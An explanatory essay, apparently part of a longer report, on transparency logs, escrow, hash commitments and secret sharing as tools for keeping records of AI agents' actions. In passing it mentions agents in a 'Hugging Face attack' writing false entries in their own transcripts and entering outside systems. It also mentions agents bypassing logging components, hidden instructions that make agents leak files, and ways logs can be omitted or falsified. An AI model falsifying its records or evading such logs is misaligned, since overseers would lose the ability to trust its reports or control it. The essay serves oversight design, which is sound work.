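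Google has since added a check in which Chrome users who opt in send a random selection of the timestamps they receive to a monitor run by Google, which looks for the matching certificates in the logs. Treitz shows that auditing of this kind removes the need to trust the log operator. Gossip does not, because an operator can leave a certificate out of every copy of the list, and everyone then sees the same root. Google's check provides a weaker guarantee than the proof because it relies on volunteers and random samples, so an attack on a handful of people could easily escape it.

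### How outside readers caught Symantec

In January 2015 Chrome began to require logging for "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority also checks the website owner's legal identity. On 14 September an authority owned by the security company Symantec issued an unauthorised preliminary certificate for google.com. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in two logs. The certificate came from an internal Symantec test and was valid for only a day, and Google had no reason to think that users had been at risk.

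The logs were more useful for checking Symantec's own investigation. Symantec reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' permission. Google's staff then found several more in the public logs with "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

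Symantec had complete access to its own systems but missed certificates that outsiders could find in a partial public record. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, lists such test certificates from as far back as 2009, so Symantec's practice of issuing them had continued through years of professional audits.

Finding the certificates achieved more because Google also made Chrome. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. After browser makers and other experts identified more problems at Symantec, Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gave a timetable for rejecting all certificates from Symantec's existing system. Anyone can complain about what the logs reveal, but *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency systems, points out that only browser makers can act on it by blocking an authority.

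### Twelve certificates that went unnoticed

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. A criminal who had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could intercept a user's traffic might see which sites the user visits or send the user to fake ones.

Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses during internal tests. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't respond until more than 18 months after the first was issued. Fina revoked some within minutes, but one issued in May 2025 remained valid until 4 September.

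Cloudflare was better equipped than almost anyone to notice the unauthorized certificates, because it operates logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about suspicious certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits three failures. The monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare had also not filtered its alerts well enough for staff to keep up, and because there were so many, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

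Outsiders found the certificates instead. Someone posted about them on the Hacker News forum on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports over the next two days and began to investigate only after a report on a public mailing list. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a Mozilla discussion list on 3 September, also described three of the certificates. By the next day, other readers of that list had pointed to an apparently unauthorised Fina certificate for an address belonging to the software company Oracle, and to certificates with malformed names.

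Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that look up addresses do not require certificates to be logged. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in those programs.

The Symantec and Fina logs were equally public, but the cases differed because someone at Google was watching for google.com. Publishing a record does not make anyone responsible for reading it, and investors likewise overlooked Silicon Valley Bank's published losses. An organisation that relies on a monitor could test it by occasionally adding a harmless false entry and timing its staff's response.

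### Probed within minutes

Certificates list the full names of the computers they cover, so the logs publish some names that companies would prefer to keep private. If Halden Freight, the invented haulage company, gets a certificate for payroll-test.halden.example, anyone can learn that it has a payroll system and is testing something on it. By April 2018 the logs contained about 249,000 names that began with "test" and 158,000 that began with "admin".

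In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) measured how quickly strangers used this information. They created 11 names, each with 12 random characters so that nobody could guess them. They revealed the names only by obtaining certificates for them, then recorded who looked for them.

| Event | Time after the name entered a log |
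|---|---|
| First lookup of the name | 73 seconds to just over 3 minutes |
| First web connection, for nine of the names | About 1 to 2 hours |
| First web connection, for the other two | Several days or more |

One visiting machine tried 30 different ports, the numbered entry points through which programs accept connections. It belonged to a network known for ignoring abuse complaints. Other readers were probably harmless, since at least one of the networks that looked up most of the names belonged to a security company. But none of the machines that connected identified itself or its purpose, though academic researchers' scanners normally do.

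An administrator who obtains a certificate before setting a password may therefore be too late. The logs also help attackers guess names that are not in them. Scheitle and colleagues combined common labels with known domains and found 18.8 million working names that they had not known about.

The same openness helps defenders. The researchers used simple text searches to find more than 126,000 likely phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords. About 63,000 imitated Apple.

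### Why hiding part of the name failed

Symantec ran a log called Deneb that concealed the first part of each name. An early draft of the second version of Certificate Transparency, by Laurie and others, had a section on redacting names this way, but the final text, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), does not include it.

Redaction would have undermined the check the logs exist to provide. Scheitle's team found a phishing site at appleid.apple.com-7etr6eti.gq. Its registered domain is only com-7etr6eti.gq, so a redacted log would have hidden "appleid.apple", the part that reveals the fraud. A careful company might still notice an unfamiliar certificate under its own domain, but it could not tell which of its computers the certificate covered. Outsiders like Zhang would have even less information.

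Website owners can already hide names by using a wildcard certificate. One for *.halden.example covers every computer directly under that domain without naming any of them, but anyone who steals the certificate's private key can impersonate them all.

### Proving an entry without showing the list

Messaging services have a similar problem, but their lists of users are more sensitive. To send Alice an encrypted message, Bob's app asks the service for her public key. A dishonest service could supply a key of its own, read the message and pass it on. Publishing everyone's keys in an ordinary log would expose the fraud, but it would also reveal who uses the service.

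Key transparency systems avoid this. *Right to History* (2026) names CONIKS, an early design of this kind, as an extension of Certificate Transparency's tree. In outline, such a system works as follows:

1. The service converts each username into a random-looking number with a secret key. The number decides where the user's entry goes in the tree.
2. At that position, the service stores a hash of the user's public key mixed with a random value.
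3. The service signs the root of the tree and publishes it.
4. When Bob's app asks for Alice's key, the service sends the key, the random value, the neighbouring hashes and a proof that it calculated her position correctly.
5. Bob's app recalculates the root. Alice's app regularly does the same for her entry and warns her if it finds a key that she did not create.

Bob receives hashes from other branches of the tree, but he can't turn them back into names. The service can also prove that a username has no entry by showing that its position is empty. Everyone still has to see the same root, or the service could show Bob and Alice different trees.

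This privacy prevents strangers from browsing the list, so nobody could stumble on a false key for Alice the way outsiders found the certificates for 1.1.1.1. The method works well when each affected person has an app that checks automatically, but poorly when discovery depends on a curious bystander.

### The same idea for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that markets where AI agents trade with one another should keep an append-only, hash-linked record of the agents' actions and decisions. *Right to History* applies Certificate Transparency's tree structure to the actions of agents on a computer.

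Keeping signed records need not slow an AI agent much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens and writes a signed record of it. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. However, only two of the existing approaches surveyed in the paper offered any way to detect tampering.

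Certificates are unusually easy to log because the log entry contains essentially the same information as the certificate the browser receives. An entry in an agent log, however, only describes something that happened elsewhere. If the software that ran Halden's agent had recorded the e-mail of bank details to a stranger as "sent invoice summary to accountant", a Merkle tree would have preserved that false statement. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did write false entries in their own transcripts.

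The software could also record nothing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and inventions in agents' logs. The researchers first had the software that ran the agent keep a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. The chain flagged none of the 28, because its hashes are still correct when an entry is missing or invented. A log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

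Two of the 2026 proposals therefore have something other than the agent write the record. In *Agent Authenticator*, a separate component holds the agent's login credentials, signs each request that needs them, and records what it signed or refused. The outside service receives the latest hash in the chain with each request, so the service can later help show whether anyone rewrote the log. In *Notarized Agents*, the outside service signs a receipt for what the agent did, encrypts it so only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log.

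| Who writes the record | What it would show about Halden's agent |
|---|---|
| The software that runs the agent | The e-mail, unless the software omits or misdescribes it |
| A separate component that holds the logins | The e-mail; copying files locally only if the agent's software reports it |
| The e-mail service | A receipt for the e-mail, if the service takes part |

An administrator can switch off the component in *Agent Authenticator*, but this leaves a provable gap in the record. An agent that broke into a service through a software flaw, or with a stolen password, might bypass the component. Only the service could then detect the break-in, and it may fail to. Receipts also wouldn't show why the agent acted, so investigators would still need its written reasoning.

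Agent logs can also have two versions. *NovaFabric* (2026) deals with this by having several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone relies on it. If outside witnesses had signed the root of the agents' message board every hour during the attack, METR's investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed earlier messages in OpenAI's copy. The roots would not have exposed the messages themselves.

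Even if a log publishes hashes instead of records, someone may be able to work out a record by guessing. A British bank account number has eight digits, so an ordinary computer could hash all 100 million possibilities within minutes and find the one that matches a published hash. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing it prevents this. It also makes deletion practical, because a company can erase a customer's record and the random value, leaving only a meaningless hash in the log. Encrypted receipts may still reveal when an agent was busy, just as the certificate logs revealed names that seemed unimportant.

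*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests giving different readers different views. Halden's auditors would see the agent's permissions and software versions, while a customer would see only the action that involved her, the reason given for it, who was responsible and how to get a remedy. Certificate Transparency can give everyone the same view because a certificate contains so little information.

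Somebody would also have to monitor the agent's log. Halden is the natural choice, as Google was for google.com, because it knows what it asked its agent to do. It would need alerts for a few unusual actions, such as sending a large file to a new address, or it would soon have Cloudflare's problem. A delay of 24 hours is tolerable for certificates that last for months, but the e-mails to the stranger took 15 minutes, so a log that updated once a day would help only with the investigation afterward.

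### Refusing unlogged actions

Certificate authorities made little use of the logs while logging was optional for most certificates. In 2016 Google announced that Chrome would require logging for all new certificates from October 2017, and it later moved the deadline to April 2018. Scheitle and colleagues found that logging rose steeply in the final weeks before the deadline. Let's Encrypt, a large authority, started logging preliminary certificates in March 2018 and soon added more than two million a day.

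Google could force the change because it controlled a large share of the browser market and only a few companies had to comply. Five authorities accounted for 99% of the certificates logged in April 2018. A website whose certificate did not meet the rule would have lost visitors immediately.

No company has that kind of power over the actions of AI agents. An e-mail provider could refuse any agent that did not supply proof of logging, but agents can often use the same websites and passwords as people, so the provider would first have to distinguish agents from people. It might also lose customers to a less demanding competitor.

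Payment networks are better placed to start, because they know their business customers and already refuse suspicious transactions. They could require a logged receipt for any payment an agent makes above a certain amount. Governments could set a similar rule for agents that control power stations or hospital equipment. Neither rule would have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, since a service can demand a receipt only from an agent that goes through its normal access process.

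## Escrow: sealed records opened only on a set condition

In escrow, a custodian keeps a record closed until a condition set in advance is met, whereas a Certificate Transparency log is open to everyone from the start. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) examines the idea for people who are afraid to be the first to complain. An employee whose manager harasses her may keep quiet because a lone accuser is easy to disbelieve and to punish. If three colleagues he has also harassed reason the same way, nobody reports him. An "allegation escrow" holds each complaint and forwards it only when a second person accuses the same man. The paper also discusses using it for whistleblowing, where two engineers might have seen the same fault.

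An escrow has five parts: a depositor, a custodian, an opening condition, a permitted reader, and proof that nobody changed the record while it was sealed. In the invented Halden Freight incident, Larkfield AI could deposit the 40-page transcript with an audit firm. The opening condition could be a dispute between the two companies about the cause, and the permitted reader could be an investigator both had accepted. As proof, Larkfield could publish a hash of the transcript on the day of the deposit.

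### Callisto's matching system

Callisto, an American non-profit, runs an allegation escrow for survivors of sexual assault at universities. GlobalGiving's *Callisto* describes an early version in which a survivor could write a time-stamped record that went to campus authorities only if someone else named the same assailant.

Callisto has since changed who reads the entries. According to Callisto's *Mission Statement*, a survivor now enters something that identifies the assailant, such as a social media handle. If another survivor enters the same handle, a Legal Options Counselor contacts each of them, explains their options, and can help them act together. Survivors keep control, but a match may not lead to a report. The system also misses a match if one survivor enters a handle and the other enters a phone number.

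There is little evidence on results. Callisto says that 15% of the entries in a two-year pilot led to a match, but doesn't say how many entries there were. The New York Health Foundation, which funded the work, reports that survivors created 280 records in the 2018–19 academic year and "submitted into a match" 87 of them, which could mean 87 matches or 87 entries waiting for a match. More than 30 of the cases went to the university officials who handle such complaints. Anyone with an American university e-mail address can now use the system, and Callisto reports accounts in 49 states and some matches of three or more survivors.

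An escrow like this works only if many people use it. Suppose a man assaults four students. If each has a 10% chance of making an entry, the chance of at least two entries is only about 5%. If each has a 50% chance, it rises to 69%. An escrow that waited for two AI developers to report the same fault would have similar trouble, because only a handful of companies could report.

### Software flaws that become public after 90 days

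Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for security flaws in widely used software. It sends the details privately to the vendor and publishes them after 90 days if the vendor has not repaired the flaw. If the vendor repairs it in time, Project Zero publishes 30 days after the repair, so that users have time to install it. A vendor that has nearly finished a repair can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has only seven days to repair it.

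The record opens on a set date, so a vendor can't keep it closed by stalling. Google Project Zero (2019), on a page updated in July 2025, says its researchers had earlier let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and that many repairs took over six months and some never came. Under the deadlines, vendors repaired 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, and one vendor responded 40% faster than before. These are Google's own figures and have no comparison group. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

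Vendors believe the deadline is firm because Google rarely moves it. The company had made ten exceptions in 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws.

The policy has also made 95 unrepaired flaws public. Google argues that this hardly helps attackers, since a report usually covers one step of an attack and the other steps take skilled work. That argument is weaker for AI agents, because a hidden instruction that makes an agent leak files may work for anyone who copies it.

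In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now names the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The notice is mainly for companies that build on someone else's product. A phone maker, for instance, can ask its chip supplier about a repair it might not otherwise have known to expect.

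In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) had "mixed feelings" about the notices, which put pressure on vendors but could cause needless panic because they don't show how serious a flaw is. Schneier also objects that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 unrepaired flaws still within the deadline. Thirty were in Apple's image-handling software. Listing them gives attackers a hint about where to look, though attackers have targeted such software for years. Six more flaws had passed the deadline unrepaired, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Google had known about the oldest for more than seven months. The list therefore embarrasses Google too, which partly answers Schneier's objection.

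### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

About 11,500 American facilities that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan includes an estimate of how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach. Neighbours have good reason to read these accident scenarios, but a terrorist could also use them to choose a target. Congress passed a law in 1999 to control public access to them, and the government opened supervised reading rooms.

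eCFR's *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* requires the government to provide at least 50 reading rooms across the country. A visitor who shows photo identification and signs in can read the scenarios for any ten facilities a month. Visitors can also read about every facility that could affect the district where they live or work. They may take notes but not make photocopies, according to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, and most rooms run by EPA require an appointment.

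At ten facilities a month, one person would need about 96 years to read the scenarios for every facility. The limit makes bulk copying very slow but still lets residents learn about the plant next door. This is looser than an escrow, since any visitor who follows the rules can read the records, but it shows how a custodian can limit how much each person reads.

Hardly anyone visits the reading rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* reports 36 visits between 2022 and 2024, or one a month nationwide. EPA had earlier asked several state and local offices that also hold the scenarios, and none had recorded a visit. EPA (2026) conceded in February that the approach has "many weaknesses", because the rooms are few and generally far from the people at risk.

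The agency still wants to keep the scenarios there. The dispute is about the rest of each plan, which Congress did not restrict. EPA put most of that material online in 2024 and removed it in April 2025. Its 2026 proposal would restore some of it, including chemical names and accident histories, but without a map. The proposal would also cancel a rule letting people who live or work within six miles of a facility request information from it directly. On 12 November, the Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

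Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, object that EPA's security argument relies on a Justice Department report from 2000. They quote the agency's admission that it knows of no new data linking public access to crime or deliberate releases. But the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, says the 2024 policy let transparency "overwhelm security concerns". The absence of attacks can't settle the dispute, because the most sensitive part of the plans has been in the reading rooms throughout.

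In March 2026 an explosion hit the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Chernila and Pacenza complain that the refinery's plan was no longer online. Residents could have read the accident scenarios at a reading room in nearby Beaumont, but only if they had gone before the explosion. A sealed or supervised record doesn't help someone who has ten minutes to decide whether to leave home. If an AI incident puts people in danger, they need a warning that does not depend on any custodian.

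### Sealing a record with a hash

Someone who opens a sealed record needs to know that it is the original. In a hash commitment, the depositor publishes a hash of the record combined with a long random value. When the depositor later reveals both, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one.

Anthropic uses hash commitments for security flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 its public ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic reveals each one in stages:

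1. Before Anthropic tells the people who maintain the software, the public sees only a hash and a date.
2. After it tells them, the entry also shows how severe the flaw is and when Claude found it.
3. When the time allowed for a repair runs out, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the document behind the hash.

An outsider can be sure from the ledger only that a document existed when its hash appeared online. The date on an entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or published the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* adds that a field can be blank if Anthropic did not know the information or chose not to commit to it.

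Withdrawn entries are another weakness. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public keeps the hash and the date but never learns what the entry covered. A dishonest company could look far-sighted by committing to ten contradictory predictions and withdrawing the nine that failed. Anthropic marks its withdrawals, so a reader could at least count them and ask why there were so many.

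Anthropic also keeps the documents itself. A commitment stops a company from changing a record unnoticed, but it doesn't make the company open the record. Someone else has to hold the record or its key to ensure that it can be opened.

### Splitting the key among five custodians

A single custodian could leak the record, lose it or refuse to open it. Threshold secret sharing reduces all three risks by splitting the key to an encrypted record among several custodians. Shamir (1979) published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret*.

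Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The depositor picks two more numbers at random, say 2 and 3, and uses them to draw a curve:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

The custodians receive the values of f at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The key is the value at zero. Three points fix a curve of this type, so any three custodians can find the key. The first three calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two custodians can't, because for any key they guess, some curve passes through it and their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

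Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) designed a two-share version for Callisto. The assailant's identifier determines a secret straight line, and each survivor's entry contains one point on it. A counselor can unlock the entries only when there are two points, because it takes two to determine the line.

Suppose each of five custodians has a 5% chance of leaking its share while it holds the record and a 90% chance of being available when the time comes to open it. If they act independently, the chance that at least three leak is

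10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Replacing 5% with 90% in the same formula gives about a 99% chance that at least three are available. Changing the number of shares needed lowers one risk and raises the other.

| Shares needed | Chance that the record leaks | Chance that the custodians can open it |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian holds the whole key | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
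| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59% |

These figures hold only if each custodian's share leaks independently of the others. If all five custodians store their shares with the same software, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every share, the risk of a leak rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared software, so adding more custodians who use it would barely help.

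Political pressure can break the assumption in the other direction. If there is a 10% chance that a government persuades all five custodians to keep a record closed, the chance of opening it falls from 99% to 89%, slightly worse than with a single custodian whom nobody pressures. Persuading three of the five would be enough to keep it closed. A sensible choice would be, say, a court, a university and an auditor in different countries, using different software. But a developer might object to giving a foreign court a share of the key, and the developer's government might forbid it.

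### Committing to training records and checking them later

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using commitments to check whether developers follow rules on large training runs. The scheme works roughly like this:

1. During training, each AI chip occasionally records a hash of the part of the model it is holding.
2. The developer keeps the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and commits to them with hashes.
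3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads the hashes they recorded.
4. The developer has to show which training run produced each one. The inspector repeats short stretches of that run, on computers both sides trust, to see whether the results match.

Regulators would also track who owns the chips, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster in secret.

The inspector needs only a small sample. Suppose a developer owns 50,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a run it wants to hide. If each of the 1,000 recorded at least one hash, an inspector who checks 150 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The developer would then have to explain a hash that matches none of its declared runs.

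This improves on a log that the developer writes alone, because the first evidence comes from the chip. But the chips would need recording software that their owner can't alter. AI chips also don't always give the same result when they repeat a calculation, so the inspector has to accept small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit.

A developer could in principle use a calculation called a zero-knowledge proof to convince an inspector that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The developer might prove that the model it sells is the one it committed to, or that its training data did not include a certain file.

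The difficulty is that these proofs take a long time to compute. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed one piece of text, which takes the model about a second to process. Training is harder to prove. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports taking 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images, for a model with 10 million parameters. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example is 20,000 times larger, and training it would take a huge number of steps.

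If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the training it covered, the 90-day run on 20,000 chips would take about 247 years to prove on the same chips. Researchers have found faster methods since 2024, but even a method 100 times faster would take about two and a half years.

Small statements take much less computation to prove. For example, a cloud provider could sign its bills for a training run, and the developer could prove that the chip-hours on them add up to less than a legal limit without showing any of the bills. The provider's signature matters because without it the developer could produce a valid proof from invented bills.

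### How little anyone has tried, and what could go wrong

Escrow has hardly been tried for AI oversight records. Shavit's scheme is still a proposal. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted safety documents, but those documents stay with the developers. Anthropic's ledger is in use, but it covers flaws in other people's software and has no outside custodian. The case for escrow therefore relies on evidence from other fields and on arithmetic.

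Security experts have long warned that a custodian makes an attractive target. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues opposed plans to give governments guaranteed access to encrypted messages, arguing that whoever stored the keys would attract the best attackers and that one break-in could expose everybody. They cited the then-recent theft of data from the US Office of Personnel Management, which had kept sensitive records for many federal agencies.

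Their warning applies less to AI records. Police wanted quick access to messages from millions of people, so the keys had to be ready at any time. An escrow for AI incidents might open only a few records a year, with weeks of notice, so the custodians could keep their key shares on computers with no network connection. Still, a custodian that held transcripts from every major developer would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. If each developer kept its own encrypted records and the custodians held only shares of the key, a thief would have to break into both. But the developer could then delete a record, so a second copy would have to be stored elsewhere.

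A custodian can also run out of money. During a funding crisis, Callisto temporarily stopped creating new accounts, though existing users could still access their records. An AI escrow that has to last ten years should have funding and a named successor in place before anyone deposits records.

A developer can make escrow pointless by agreeing only to a condition that will never be met. If Larkfield's transcript opens when "a final court judgment finds wilful misconduct", Larkfield can keep it sealed permanently by settling every lawsuit. One way to test a proposed condition is to apply it to past events. The logs of the Hugging Face attack would have stayed sealed under a condition based on SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm, but would have opened under a condition that an agent had entered an outside system without permission. As a further safeguard, the record could follow Project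 Zero's method and open on a fixed date unless a judge found a specific reason to keep it closed, so the depositor would no longer benefit from delay.

Omissions are harder to deal with, because custodians can't check records they aren't allowed to read. Some records never reach the custodian. BioLab, a chemical plant in Georgia that burned in 2024, stored reactive chemicals that federal rules on risk management plans did not cover, according to The Atlanta Focal. An AI developer could also deposit a transcript with the worst hour missing, and its hash would still match years later.

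Opening a few deposits at random would discourage developers from depositing incomplete records. If one deposit in ten were incomplete, an auditor who opened 30 and could recognise the gaps would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. To recognise a gap, the auditor needs a second record made by someone else. METR's investigators could tell that transcripts were missing only because they also had the agents' message board. An escrow for agent logs should therefore also take records from the cloud provider or the services the agent used, because the developer can't edit those records before the deposit.
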